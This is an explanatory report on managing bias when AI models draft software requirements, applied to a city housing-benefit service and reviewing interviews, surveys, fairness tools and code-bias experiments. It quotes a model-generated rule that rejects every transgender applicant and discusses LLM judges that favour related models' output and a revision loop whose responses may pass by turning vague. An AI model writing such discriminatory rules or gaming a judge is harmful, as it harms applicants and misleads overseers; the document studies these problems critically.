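Research on fairness in AI systems describes in more detail what happens when a team tries to manage bias. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people from 23 countries. The interviewees had about four and a half years of experience on average, and many were researchers, data scientists or AI engineers.

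Some of them confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. By that standard, a benefits model that was right about every applicant with a smartphone and wrong about the 10% without one would count as fair, because it would be 90% accurate.

At least ten of the 26 participants used no formal technique to promote fairness. About six said their organisations did not document fairness requirements, and one of these said everything went through internal meetings. By contrast, a data science manager put fairness into the templates for planning each round of work, broke results down by gender, age and region, and recorded it all in Jira, a project-tracking tool.

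Many interviewees put fairness behind features, performance or deadlines, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake", though others said they would extend a deadline to deal with it. The data science manager warned that teams would give fairness a low priority unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement. This is one person's opinion, but it is a good reason to write fairness into a specification, where a developer has to build it and a tester can check it.

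One interviewee tested a chatbot by asking the same question as a Christian and as a Muslim and comparing the answers. A city could use this kind of counterfactual test on a drafting tool. The same interviewee also described rewording questions many times and picking the versions in which the chatbot reacted less to sensitive attributes. That may be a good way to find a better prompt, but as a test it would make the chatbot look fairer than it is for people who word their questions differently.

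Another interviewee had too few examples to model customers with incomes above 10 million dollars, and treated them as outliers. This probably does very rich customers little harm, but the same reasoning would remove a small group of tenants with unusual needs.

*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) looked at what organisations and practitioners publish outside academic journals, such as blog posts, reports and technical articles. From 65 of these, it collected 202 passages on how to manage fairness requirements during development. The largest group, 55 passages, was about training models and reducing their bias. Another 31 were about monitoring and 30 about data. Only 14, or 7%, were about requirements and policy, even though every search included the word "requirement" or "specification".

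Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current efforts are mainly reactive. Their counts support the narrower claim that people write more about fixing models than about deciding what the models should do. Writers may write more about training methods because there is more to explain.

A survey of practitioners had a similar result, however. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, asked 155 people with machine learning experience to rate 28 practices for their effect on fairness, how often people apply them and how much effort they take. Each person rated nine or ten, so each practice got about 50 ratings. The respondents were mostly young and European, and most had been in their current role for three years or less.

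Only four practices were in the most frequently used group, and all four involve preparing data, for example by adding records from an underrepresented group. Respondents rated using interviews, surveys or focus groups to find out what fairness requires as one of the practices with the highest impact. They also rated it as one of the three most laborious, and its frequency as average. Teams seem to favour practices that fit their existing work, such as preparing data, which data scientists already do.

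*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 practitioners to investigate why people adopt fairness toolkits, software such as IBM's AIF360 that measures or reduces bias in a model's decisions. It estimated how strongly various factors predicted people's intention to use a toolkit and their actual use of one. The estimates are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when a factor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same, the outcome is on average half a standard deviation higher.

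Expecting the toolkit to work well was the strongest predictor of intention to use it (0.47), followed by habit (0.32). Habit was the strongest predictor of actual use, at about 0.45, the value implied by the paper's other statistics for that link. The paper gives 0.543, which looks like a misprint. Organisational support had no significant link with either outcome.

Managers may still be able to help. A non-significant result does not rule out an effect, and a team can have support and resources without a deadline that leaves time for fairness work. The finding about habit is partly circular, since people who use a toolkit every week will call it a habit. Still, a bias check that is part of every draft seems more likely to last than one that depends on somebody remembering it.

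### What a team can do with a bought model

The city could not run AIF360 on its draft specification, because such toolkits compare decisions about people in different groups and a specification contains none yet. It also could not rebalance the model's training data or change how the model learns, because it only buys access to the finished model.

Some practices do not depend on that access. In *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 professionals working on four AI projects, including a sign language translator and a facial recognition system. They sorted the responses to bias into five groups: enriching the data, adjusting the model, responding to crises, building diverse teams and reviewing ethics. The table applies these practices, and those from the survey of 155 practitioners, to the housing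 case.

| Practice | Possible with a bought model? | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people what fairness requires | Yes | Interview tenants, caseworkers and librarians before drafting |
| Balancing or enriching data | Only data the team supplies | Add notes from the library to the app reviews in the prompt |
| Building fairness into training | No | Ask the supplier what it has done and tested |
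| Comparing models | Yes | Give several models the same brief |
| Testing with varied cases | Yes | Change the applicant in the prompt and compare the drafts |
| Correcting the output | Yes | Edit the draft before anyone builds from it |
| Diverse teams and ethics review | Yes | Give a tenant or librarian a say in approval |
| Crisis response | Yes | Offer a paper form while developers fix the online one |

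The city therefore cannot train a fairer model, the practice that gets the most space in the grey literature. Many of the remaining practices involve talking to people, which the surveyed practitioners considered effective but hard work. A supplier may already have reduced some kinds of bias, but it doesn't know which of the city's tenants lack a phone.

Crisis response also needs some planning. A professional interviewed by de Souza Santos and colleagues described a team that kept going back to the research literature for a better model while the client kept asking about the software. A tenant who cannot apply still has rent due at the end of the month, so the city needs a temporary way to take applications even if the team has not yet found the cause.

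### Managing bias as a process

Official guidance generally recommends managing bias for as long as a system is in use. Special Publication 1270, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2022, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and their history. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data and the methods used to process data. Human bias comes from the way people think. NIST warns that technical fixes deal with only part of the problem. In the housing case, a better model would not help much if the city had consulted only people who use its app.

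The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several relevant documents. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and effects on people, keeping records and reviewing how well these measures work. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias and ways to measure it. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers how to treat bias only in machine learning that sorts things into categories or predicts numbers, so it does not directly apply to a model that drafts text.

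None of this guidance is specifically about drafting requirements with AI, but its main ideas can be summarised as a cycle of naming an owner, identifying the affected groups, measuring bias, acting on the results and keeping records.

The surveys do not show how many organisations have made someone responsible for bias in AI-drafted requirements. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, developers, testers, managers, clients and subject experts all helped to interpret fairness requirements. Having many viewpoints is useful, but one person should be responsible and have the authority to delay a release. In the city, this should probably be the head of the benefits service, because a developer would have to delay their own work.

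**Identifying the affected groups.** A risk assessment could identify these groups, but only 12 of the 32 practitioners who used AI for requirements reported assessing risk, and an assessment may cover only privacy and security. The people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed mostly described getting fairness requirements from clients, supervisors, experts and co-workers, who may know about the affected groups without belonging to them. A city could start with its own records of who applies on paper, who asks for an interpreter and who starts an application but never finishes it.

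**Measure.** Of the 32, 22 reported checking accuracy and reliability, but those checks don't measure bias. A simple way to measure bias in a draft is to list the groups and what each must be able to do, then count how many of those needs the draft covers. With ten groups and three tasks (applying, hearing the decision and appealing), there are 30 needs to cover. As with the coverage scores for user stories, a draft can have a high total and still miss every need of one group, so the city should also look at each group's score.

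**Act.** Reported practice is strongest here, because most of the 32 had people review AI suggestions and let them override the model. But overriding helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a suggested requirement. Acting can also mean adding a requirement, paying for an interview or delaying the release, none of which a reviewer can do if they can only approve or reject suggestions.

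Only 12 of the 32 kept records of AI-generated requirements. Suppose a tenant complains next year that the city's form rejects anyone without a mobile number. If the city has kept the prompt, the model's name and the original draft, it can find out whether the model introduced that rule and check the other requirements from the same draft. Without them, it can fix the rule but has to guess where else to look. The record should also list any groups the city decided not to provide for, and why, so that somebody can challenge the decision later.

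None of the ten practices in the survey involves repeating a check after the tool or its users change. Monitoring was the second most common topic in the grey literature, but those passages were about AI systems in use, not drafting tools. Drafting tools also need repeated checks, because the supplier can replace the underlying model and the tenants change. A check made when few refugees lived in the city may miss the languages that applicants need now.

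### Proposed frameworks

Researchers have proposed frameworks that would build some of these steps into the tools. *Towards Human-AI Synergy in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) presents the Human-AI RE Synergy Model (HARE-SM). Under its four principles, people make the final decisions and can see where an AI-generated requirement came from, trace bias to particular models or source data, and adjust the system to different stakeholders' concerns.

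The researchers have built a prototype for one small part of this, writing acceptance criteria (the conditions a finished feature has to meet). The user enters a user story and selects several models, and the tool shows their suggestions side by side. The user can accept, edit or regenerate each suggestion, and the tool logs these choices. For the story about photographing payslips, one model might suggest a limit on file size while another suggests an alternative for people who cannot take photos. Comparing them could reveal an assumption that the user would miss in a single draft, unless all the models shared it.

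The log would help with the recording step, but the prototype has no working bias check. Abbasi and colleagues plan to analyse the logs for signs of bias later. When the paper appeared, they had also not yet run their planned experiments on reducing bias or their trials with practitioners. In one trial, eight to ten practitioners would try the tool on a few real stories. Another would compare AI-assisted and manual work on 20 stories by time, edits and errors. The researchers also intend to evaluate fairness, but they do not say how they would measure it. The prototype needs an existing user story, so it cannot help if nobody has written one for the applicant without a smartphone.

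Fair CRISP-DM, a framework by Singh and colleagues for machine learning projects, covers more of the cycle. According to Boufaied and colleagues, it recommends technical measures during training, as well as planning audits, considering human supervision and setting up an appeals process. An appeals process would help the city whether or not the finished benefits system contains AI. If the city recorded why appeals succeeded, it would learn about needs the specification had missed, though only from people who had managed to apply.

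### From reported practice to less bias

None of these surveys and interviews measured whether a practice reduced bias in a specification or a finished product. They rely on people's descriptions of their own work, and Hess and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate how closely they follow recommended practice. Even an honest answer gives little indication of how well a team carries out a practice. Suppose two cities review every requirement that a model drafts, and each draft contains ten biased ones. If reviewers catch seven in one city and only one in the other, both cities would still truthfully report human review.

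Practitioners' opinions about what works are not much better as evidence. In the survey by Voria and colleagues, none of the 28 practices fell into a low-impact group. Perhaps they all help, but people may assume that anything presented as a fairness practice improves fairness. Respondents chose "I have no idea" for about 4% of the impact ratings, which the researchers take as a sign of expertise. That figure is surprisingly low for a list that includes specialised methods such as mutation testing for the causes of unfairness. Each practice came with a short description and an example, so some respondents may have been judging how convincing the description sounded.

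Even if somebody measured the bias in organisations' products, comparing the organisations could mislead readers about whether the practices work. A company may adopt every practice on the list after a discrimination scandal, while one that has never looked for bias may adopt none. The practices would then be associated with more known bias, even if they were reducing it.

A fairer comparison would give similar teams the same brief, assign a practice to half of them at random, and ask people who know the tenants to count stereotyped and missing requirements without knowing which team wrote each draft. A single city can more simply keep the AI's original draft alongside the reviewed version and ask the librarian what changed for people who apply without a phone. However, 20 of the 32 practitioners did not report keeping records of AI-generated requirements.

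## Writing fairness into a specification and testing the drafting tool

Before the librarian can judge whether a review improved a draft, somebody has to decide what the specification should achieve. A requirement like "The system shall be fair" does not help, because no tester could show that a system fails it. Nguyen and colleagues define a fairness requirement as an explicit, verifiable and context-specific statement of how a system should treat people equitably.

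In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) give an example of a requirement that is too vague, which says a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". "Fairly" could refer to approval rates or to errors, and "financial background" could cover income, job history or address. They want such a requirement to name the people it protects, the characteristics that should not affect the decision, the data that may affect it for a good reason, and the definition of fairness. Their example of a good reason is a rule that stops blind people from taking a driving test.

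A tester also needs to know which decision to examine, how large a difference is acceptable and where the data come from. For housing benefit, the result might be:

| Part | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approving or refusing an application |
| Groups | People who apply by phone, and people who apply on paper or from a shared computer |
| Measure | The share of eligible applicants whom the city wrongly refuses |
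| Threshold | A difference of at most 5 percentage points |
| Data | A yearly random sample with at least 500 eligible applicants per group, which caseworkers reassess without seeing the first decision |
| Exceptions | Income, rent and household size may affect the decision, and disability may affect the supplement for disabled tenants |

The threshold has to suit the sample size. If the city wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants in both groups, the rates in samples of 500 per group will still differ by more than 2 percentage points about one time in seven, so a 2-point threshold would often fail a system that treats both groups alike. A 5-point threshold would almost never do so, but it would usually miss a real gap of 4 points. To keep chance differences within about 1 point, the city would need roughly 3,650 eligible applicants per group.

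The groups here are defined by how people applied, which the city already knows. Checking for bias by ethnicity would be harder. Ramadan and colleagues point out that EU law forbids discrimination and requires bias checks for high-risk AI systems, while data protection law in most cases prohibits collecting the sensitive data those checks need. They suggest testing with data about invented people that statistically resembles data about real people.

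The specification must also cover proxies for protected attributes, such as postcodes. In 2016, Amazon's delivery software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free-delivery service, although it didn't use anyone's ethnicity. Information about a protected attribute can also come from another part of the system. In Ramadan and colleagues' banking example, an identity check lawfully uses nationality and passes a risk score to the software that sets credit limits. If the city's service had a similar check, the specification could prohibit the use of that score in benefit decisions.

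### Why somebody has to choose the measure

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are eligible. The table compares three ways of deciding, listing the figure for group A first.

| Rule | Approved | Eligible people refused | Approved people who are ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 60 / 30 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Equal approval rates | 45 / 45 | 25% / 0% | 0% / 33% |
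| 10% mistakes in each direction | 58 / 34 | 10% / 10% | 7% / 21% |

The first rule approves every eligible person and nobody else, but misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. The second rule achieves parity with the same total number of approvals, but only by refusing 15 eligible people in A and approving 15 ineligible people in B. The third rule, which is more like a real system, refuses 10% of eligible people and approves 10% of ineligible people in both groups, so the error rates are equal. But an approved person in B is three times as likely to be ineligible as one in A, because B has more ineligible applicants.

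A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, involved such a conflict. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates were unequal across groups. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair by two other measures, equal accuracy and predictive parity (predictions that are equally reliable for each group). Both sides could be right about the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the common definitions of fairness can all hold at once only if the algorithm is perfect and the groups are identical.

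For a benefit based on need, wrongful refusals are a better main measure than approval rates. The gap in approvals is still worth investigating, because Group B may have less need, or many of its members may fail a residence rule that has little to do with need.

The city must also define eligibility carefully. Ramadan and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care to represent medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the city treated its past approvals as the correct answers, anyone it had wrongly refused would count as ineligible, and the measured error would be zero. The requirement therefore has caseworkers reassess the applications.

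A language model could usefully produce the table above and suggest a measure. But it cannot settle the choice for the stakeholders, because the choice determines who bears the harm from mistakes. A tenant who is wrongly refused can lose their home. A wrongful approval costs the city money, which the tenant may later have to pay back. The treasurer and the tenants' association may weigh these harms differently without either being wrong about a fact, so a more capable model would not remove the disagreement. Magalhães and colleagues note that practitioners also often disagree about which notion of fairness applies and how to balance it against accuracy. If a developer just accepts the model's suggestion, the city has made a political decision, possibly without anyone responsible for it noticing.

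### Requirements for people an error rate leaves out

The tenant without a smartphone may never appear in an error rate, so the specification needs a different kind of requirement for them, such as "WHEN an applicant has no mobile number, THE SYSTEM SHALL accept the application and send the decision by post". A tester can check this in a few minutes without statistics or sensitive data.

Published advice on accessible design is a good source of such requirements, though it often needs rewriting. In *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems*, Madugalla, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned 62 design guidelines into 67 requirements for disaster warning apps. The requirements cover older adults, rural users, colour-blind users and people with few digital skills. For example, the guideline "avoid colour-only communication" became a requirement that critical warnings also use text,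 icons, patterns or labels.

The researchers built a prototype and evaluated it in six interviews and eight walkthroughs. These covered 84% of the requirements and produced positive evidence for 70%. Few people took part, but the method also revealed conflicts between needs. For instance, letting users choose their own colours can help colour-blind people but confuse people who do not understand the settings.

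Work on gender takes a similar approach. *GIRE* (Nunes, Moreira and Araujo, 2023) proposes a conceptual model for gender-inclusive requirements, which sets out the concepts a team should consider and how they relate. Three product teams in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) instead used GenderMag, a method based on five problem-solving styles that differ statistically between genders. One is how people learn a new tool, which ranges from trying things out to following a set process. Under GenderMag, a product has an inclusivity bug if it supports only one end of such a range.

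In the housing case, this could lead to a requirement that the form list every step and required document before the first question. That is much better than "As a woman, I want a simpler form", because it addresses an obstacle that a person of any gender may face.

### Tools that suggest what to protect

ReFair, which Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024) present in *ReFAIR*, automates one part of this work. It reads user stories for software that uses machine learning and recommends "sensitive features", characteristics that could lead to unfair results. The city could use it on a story about scoring applications for fraud. The story about photographing payslips involves no learning task, so ReFair is not designed for it. The tool works in four steps:

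1. It converts the story into a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. One classifier picks the most likely application domain from a list of 34, such as education or health.
3. Another classifier picks the machine-learning tasks that the story probably involves, such as grouping similar records.
4. ReFair looks up the sensitive features for that domain and for those tasks in a catalogue, and recommends the ones that appear in both lists.

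In an example from Ferrara and colleagues, a marketer wants to find customers with similar preferences. ReFair selects the domain "finance and marketing" and three learning tasks, and recommends the characteristics activity, age, gender, geography, sex and race. This list leaves out disability, although the researchers consider it complete. The catalogue comes from a survey of more than 250 datasets used in fairness research, so it is unlikely to include characteristics that those datasets rarely record.

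The researchers tested ReFair on 12,401 user stories that ChatGPT wrote, after removing about 3,000 poor ones. The best classifiers reached F1 scores of about 98% for the domain and 90% for the learning tasks. ReFair recommended exactly the expected features for 11,969 stories, or 97%, although a summary in the paper gives 90%.

These figures show that ReFair can recognise the domain and task in stories of this type, but not that it finds the features that matter. The expected answers came from the same catalogue that ReFair uses, so a recommendation counted as correct whenever the domain and tasks were right. The stories may also have been unusually easy to classify, because the prompts to ChatGPT named the domain and the technique. For example, the marketer's story contains the words "nearest neighbor search", which few marketers would write.

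In surveys, 150 practitioners rated a sample of the stories about 4 out of 5 or higher for realism, but a realistic story can still be easier to classify than a typical one. Ferrara and colleagues also collected 119 requirements written by 20 machine learning engineers. They had no correct answers for these, so they could not calculate ReFair's accuracy. However, they noticed that ReFair had trouble with the generic stories written by engineers who did not know the domain well, and these engineers most need advice.

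Ramadan and colleagues plan two other tools for later steps. One would help engineers fill in a template for fairness requirements, and the other would check designs against the completed template. In their example, a loan system sends people with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, the check should flag this before anyone builds the system. They have published the plan but no test results.

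Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) describe Bita, a chatbot that searches fairness research and reviews test plans for missing groups. Given a plan for a sign language translator, it pointed out that the plan had no tests with older signers or different signing speeds. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers demonstrated Bita on only two systems and did not measure how many gaps it missed.

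### Testing the drafting tool

A precise requirement helps only if it gets into the specification. The city can test whether its drafting tool treats groups of users differently by keeping the project brief the same, changing only the description of the users, and comparing the drafts. No published study appears to have done this for requirements, so the test below adapts methods used to test other kinds of output.

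The most formal of these is CAFFE, which Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) present in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is structured like an ordinary software test. The tester records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model and its settings, and how similar two answers must be to pass. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, using 1,508 entries from a dataset of stereotypes, and compares the answers.

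On questions, GPT-4o mini failed 71% of the pairs, Mistral 7B 85% and Llama 2 7B 92%. These numbers are hard to interpret as rates of bias. Each model answered each prompt only once, and most models word their answers differently every time, so some pairs would have failed even with two identical prompts. The result also depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. In a smaller sample, the chosen measure failed 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs, while another, which uses a language model to represent meaning, failed at most about 6%. The researchers chose the first measure because it flagged the most pairs, but they had no independent way to tell which of those were unfair.

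They acknowledge that the two questions in a pair can call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and good answers would probably differ.

Overall similarity would be a particularly poor measure for specifications because, like a total coverage score, it can hide the loss of the paper form. It is better to check for each requirement separately. The condition to test is:

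P(r appears | brief, group a) = P(r appears | brief, group a′)

Here r is a requirement, and a and a′ are two descriptions of the users. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sets a similar condition for language models in general: every behaviour should be equally likely when only the demographic wording of the prompt changes.

Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, come closest to such a test. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build personal websites and online shops, and changed only the name and age of the person asking. They used five names for each of four groups and generated ten websites per name, task and model. This gave 800 websites, each generated in a new chat. In a sample of 120 personal websites, 30 per group, ten had a photo gallery, and all ten were for older people. Fifteen of the websites for young men had a contact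 section, compared with six of those for young women.

Their experiment varied the developer, not the users of the software, so it does not show how a model would treat a brief about elderly tenants. But it does show that a model can add or omit whole sections because of a detail unrelated to the task. Such differences are hard to notice from a single result. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build their own websites with ChatGPT. Thirteen noticed that it had personalised the content, but none mentioned the design or the code.

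For the housing case, the developer could write one brief and add either "Most applicants are aged 30 to 50" or "Most applicants are over 70". *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) similarly puts a short description of a person before a task that never changes. The developer should try several wordings of each description, start a new session for every draft, and generate about 100 drafts per version. Somebody then removes the words that reveal the version before a reader checks each draft against a list of requirements. A program could do this check, but people should review a sample, as in the summer-camp comparison.

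With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Requirement | Drafts for ages 30 to 50 | Drafts for over 70 | Gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message with the decision | 88 | 81 | 7 | up to 10 |
| Way to appeal | 70 | 40 | 30 | up to 14 |
| Application on paper | 10 | 35 | 25 | up to 12 |
| All messages to a relative | 0 | 22 | 22 | up to 9 |

The last column shows the limit that the gap between two sets of 100 drafts would stay within in 95% of cases if the description of the users made no difference. The developer can estimate this limit by randomly splitting the 200 drafts into two sets of 100 many times and recording the gap each time. As a simple additional check, the developer can generate two sets from the same version and compare them.

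In this example, the gap for text messages could easily be due to chance, but the other three gaps almost certainly are not. With a list of 60 requirements, about three would exceed their limits by chance, so the developer should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Entezami and Endres did.

A few drafts per version would not be enough. *Bias Ahead* (Voria, De Lucia and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt three times per model to allow for random variation. Even with three runs, a requirement that appears in 30% of drafts has a 34% chance (0.7³) of being absent from all of them.

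### Which differences are right

Once the statistics show which gaps are real, people have to decide which are wrong. In the invented results, the missing appeals are a clear fault, because older tenants have the same right to challenge a decision. Sending all messages to a relative relies on a stereotype, although letting any applicant choose a contact person would be a good requirement. The paper form is a less obvious case. It makes sense that drafts for older people include it more often, but some 40-year-olds need it too, so the city should add it to both versions.

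Some requirements should differ between versions of the brief. If one version describes blind users and the other sighted users, screen-reader support should appear far more often in drafts from the first. A test based on equal rates would count this correct response as a fault. The drafts for blind users would be biased if they added screen-reader support but left out the way to appeal that sighted users were given.

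Before they see any drafts, the reviewers should sort the list into requirements that belong in every version and requirements that may vary for a stated reason, so that they don't explain away awkward results afterwards. Applying, hearing the decision and appealing belong in the first group, while screen-reader support and translation belong in the second. The final specification for a real service that anyone may use needs both kinds, whichever users the brief mentions.

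The comparison also can't detect a requirement that is missing from every draft. If none of the drafts includes a way to apply from a library computer, the gap is zero and the tool passes. The city therefore has to check how often each requirement on the list appears, as well as the gaps. The list should come from people who know the tenants.

### Letting one model check another

Testing shows what a tool tends to do, but the city may also want to catch problems in each draft. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) proposes a system in which one model writes a response, a second judges it and a third rewrites it. The judge receives the response and 15 ethical guidelines, but not the original request. If it marks the response unsafe, it quotes the offending words and explains the problem. The third model then revises the text and returns it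 to the judge, repeating this until the judge marks it safe. The Fairness Monitor Agent applies a related idea to generated code.

The researchers drew the guidelines from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the test, they took 360 prompts from *SCOPE* (2026), a dataset of prompt pairs like CAFFE's. They had a model make the prompts more provocative where necessary and kept the 262 that produced an unsafe response. They then tried all eight ways of assigning GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the three roles.

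Every response eventually passed, which the paper reports as 100% compliance. But the process revised each response until the judge passed it, so any run that finished had to score 100%. One response took 144 rounds, and after that many revisions a response may pass because it has become too vague to object to. No human reviewers checked whether the final responses were fair or still answered the question.

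The number of violations also depended heavily on the judge. In each row below, the writer and reviser stay the same and only the judge changes.

| Writer and reviser | Violations with GPT as judge | Violations with Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, GPT | 621 | 398 |
| GPT, Claude | 613 | 368 |
| Claude, GPT | 1,763 | 445 |
| Claude, Claude | 675 | 221 |

GPT recorded about 1.6 to 4 times as many violations as Claude in every row. It may have caught real problems that Claude missed, or raised more false alarms, and there is no way to tell without human judgements. The researchers cite evidence that models rate their own output, and that of related models, more favourably, so they recommend mixing model families. That may reduce favouritism, but it would not remove assumptions that the families share.

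The researchers tested answers to provocative prompts, not specifications. In a draft for the city, a judge of this kind could well catch the rule that skips optional questions for applicants over 70, since one guideline forbids classifying people by sensitive attributes. It might also flag the disability supplement, which uses such an attribute for a good reason. By design, the judge receives neither the brief nor any information about the tenants, so it has no basis for flagging the lack of a paper form. The city could give it the list of groups and their needs to check against, but people would still have to write that list.

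## How a specification changes the fairness of the code built from it

Suppose the city's specification requires only that the system decide who qualifies for housing benefit. An applicant's record contains income, rent and household size, but also sex, age, marital status and employment status. The specification does not define which of these should count, so the coding agent has to choose. Several experiments have measured how models make that choice, and one of them removed the requirements step from a chain of AI agents to test its effect.

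Nearly all of these experiments use short programs that make a decision about a person. They can show whether a program treats two applicants differently, but not whether a service leaves out some users, such as a tenant who applies from a library.

### Testing a program one attribute at a time

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, ran the experiments closest to the city's problem. They used 343 tasks about social benefits, university places, licences, jobs and similar matters, from a benchmark some of them introduced in *Bias Unveiled* (2024). In each task, the model receives a list of a person's attributes and has to write a function that returns yes or no. Some of the attributes are relevant to the decision, and others are among seven that the researchers treat as protected: race, age, gender, religion, marital status, education and employment status.

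In one task, the model has to write the condition for choosing someone suitable to be a journalist. The relevant attributes are the person's degree subject and communication skills. One generated program accepted people only if they met this condition:

`gender != 'transgender' and major == 'journalism'`

The sign `!=` means "is not", so the program rejects every transgender applicant. To find such conditions, the researchers test each program for counterfactual consistency. They change one attribute of the person at a time, starting with gender, and the program fails if its answer changes.

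The Code Bias Score is the percentage of programs that fail for at least one attribute:

Code Bias Score = 100 × N_b / N_e

Here N_b is the number of biased programs and N_e is the number of programs that run. If 72 of 294 running programs are biased, the score is 24.49%. The score does not measure how many people a program would harm.

### Single models and fairness prompts

Four models each wrote five programs per task, or 1,715 in total. The table shows their scores at the default temperature of 1.0, at a temperature of 0.2, and with two kinds of fairness prompt. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token, so at 0.2 it mostly picks the most probable one.

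| Model | Default | Temperature 0.2 | "Step by step" prompt | "Fair developer" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.58% | 69.12% | 72.65% | 68.66% |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 40.06% | 19.36% | 55.51% | 49.10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 38.60% | 36.65% | 48.78% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34% | 65.19% | 25.72% | 25.13% |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that bias is built into the models' weights, partly because CodeLlama's most probable programs were its most biased. But codechat-bison showed the opposite pattern, and some of the temperature figures cannot be right. At a temperature of 0.4, the paper reports a bias score for codechat-bison of 21.81% overall and 27.02% for age alone, which is impossible because every program that is biased on age also counts towards the overall score. From these results, a team can safely conclude only that it should test a tool at the settings it will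 use.

The first fairness prompt asked the model to think step by step and "consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness". The second also told the model that it was a fair and impartial developer. Five of the eight results were significantly worse than the default. CodeLlama improved by about three percentage points with each prompt. The remaining result, Claude's 36.65%, is probably a copying error, because the overall score and all seven attribute scores in that row match those in the temperature table for Claude without a fairness prompt.

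Rabbi and colleagues suggest that when a model writes out its reasoning, this brings out the stereotypes it has learned, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that an instruction to be fair draws the model's attention to gender and religion without specifying how to handle them, and some models then write rules about them.

### Taking the requirements engineer out of the team

The next experiment used FlowGen, a system in which copies of GPT-3.5 play the members of a software team. The requirements engineer turns the task into a requirements document. The architect writes a design from it, and the developer writes the code. The tester writes and runs tests and reports failures to the developer. Other agents review each document and suggest changes, up to three times.

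When FlowGen's four roles worked in sequence, 24.49% of the programs were biased. Rabbi and colleagues compare this with 60.58% for GPT-3.5 without a team, but the figure was only 35.95% when FlowGen's developer worked alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from other differences between the two set-ups, such as the wording of the prompts, and about 11 points came from the rest of the team. When the agents held planning meetings first, 31.33% of the programs were biased.

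The researchers removed some of the roles to find out which ones matter. They report what share of the 343 programs ran, so readers can calculate the approximate number.

| Agents in the team | Programs that ran | Biased | Employment status | Education | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 294 | 24.49% | 12.24% | 13.61% | 4.42% | 3.06% |
| All but the tester | 255 | 20.78% | 10.98% | 10.98% | 3.53% | 3.14% |
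| Architect and developer | 211 | 36.97% | 24.17% | 18.48% | 7.11% | 1.90% |
| Requirements engineer and developer | 254 | 33.07% | 19.69% | 24.80% | 14.57% | 5.51% |
| Developer only | 331 | 35.95% | 20.85% | 20.24% | 6.65% | 0.91% |

The paper's summary says that removing the requirements engineer alone raised the score to 36.97%. In fact, the researchers removed the tester at the same time, so the right comparison is with the team that lacked only the tester, which scored 20.78%. The gap is 16.2 points. To see whether chance could explain it, one can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

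standard error = √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of programs, 211 and 255, and p is the share of biased programs in the two groups combined, 131 out of 466 or 0.28. The standard error is 4.2 points, so the gap is 3.9 standard errors, compared with the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 9,000 comparisons.

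| Change to the team | Scores compared | Gap | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the requirements engineer (no tester in either team) | 20.78% and 36.97% | 16.2 points | 3.9 |
| Removing the architect (no tester in either team) | 20.78% and 33.07% | 12.3 points | 3.1 |
| Telling all four roles to consider fairness | 24.49% and 31.06% | 6.6 points | 1.8 |
| Removing the tester | 24.49% and 20.78% | 3.7 points | 1.0 |

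These calculations are approximate because they treat the two groups of programs as independent, although both come from the same 343 tasks. Each team also attempted each task only once, and the team without the requirements engineer produced far fewer programs that ran. If all the programs that failed to run had been unbiased, the scores would be 15.5% with the requirements engineer and 22.7% without. That gap is still 2.4 standard errors, so the effect is probably real.

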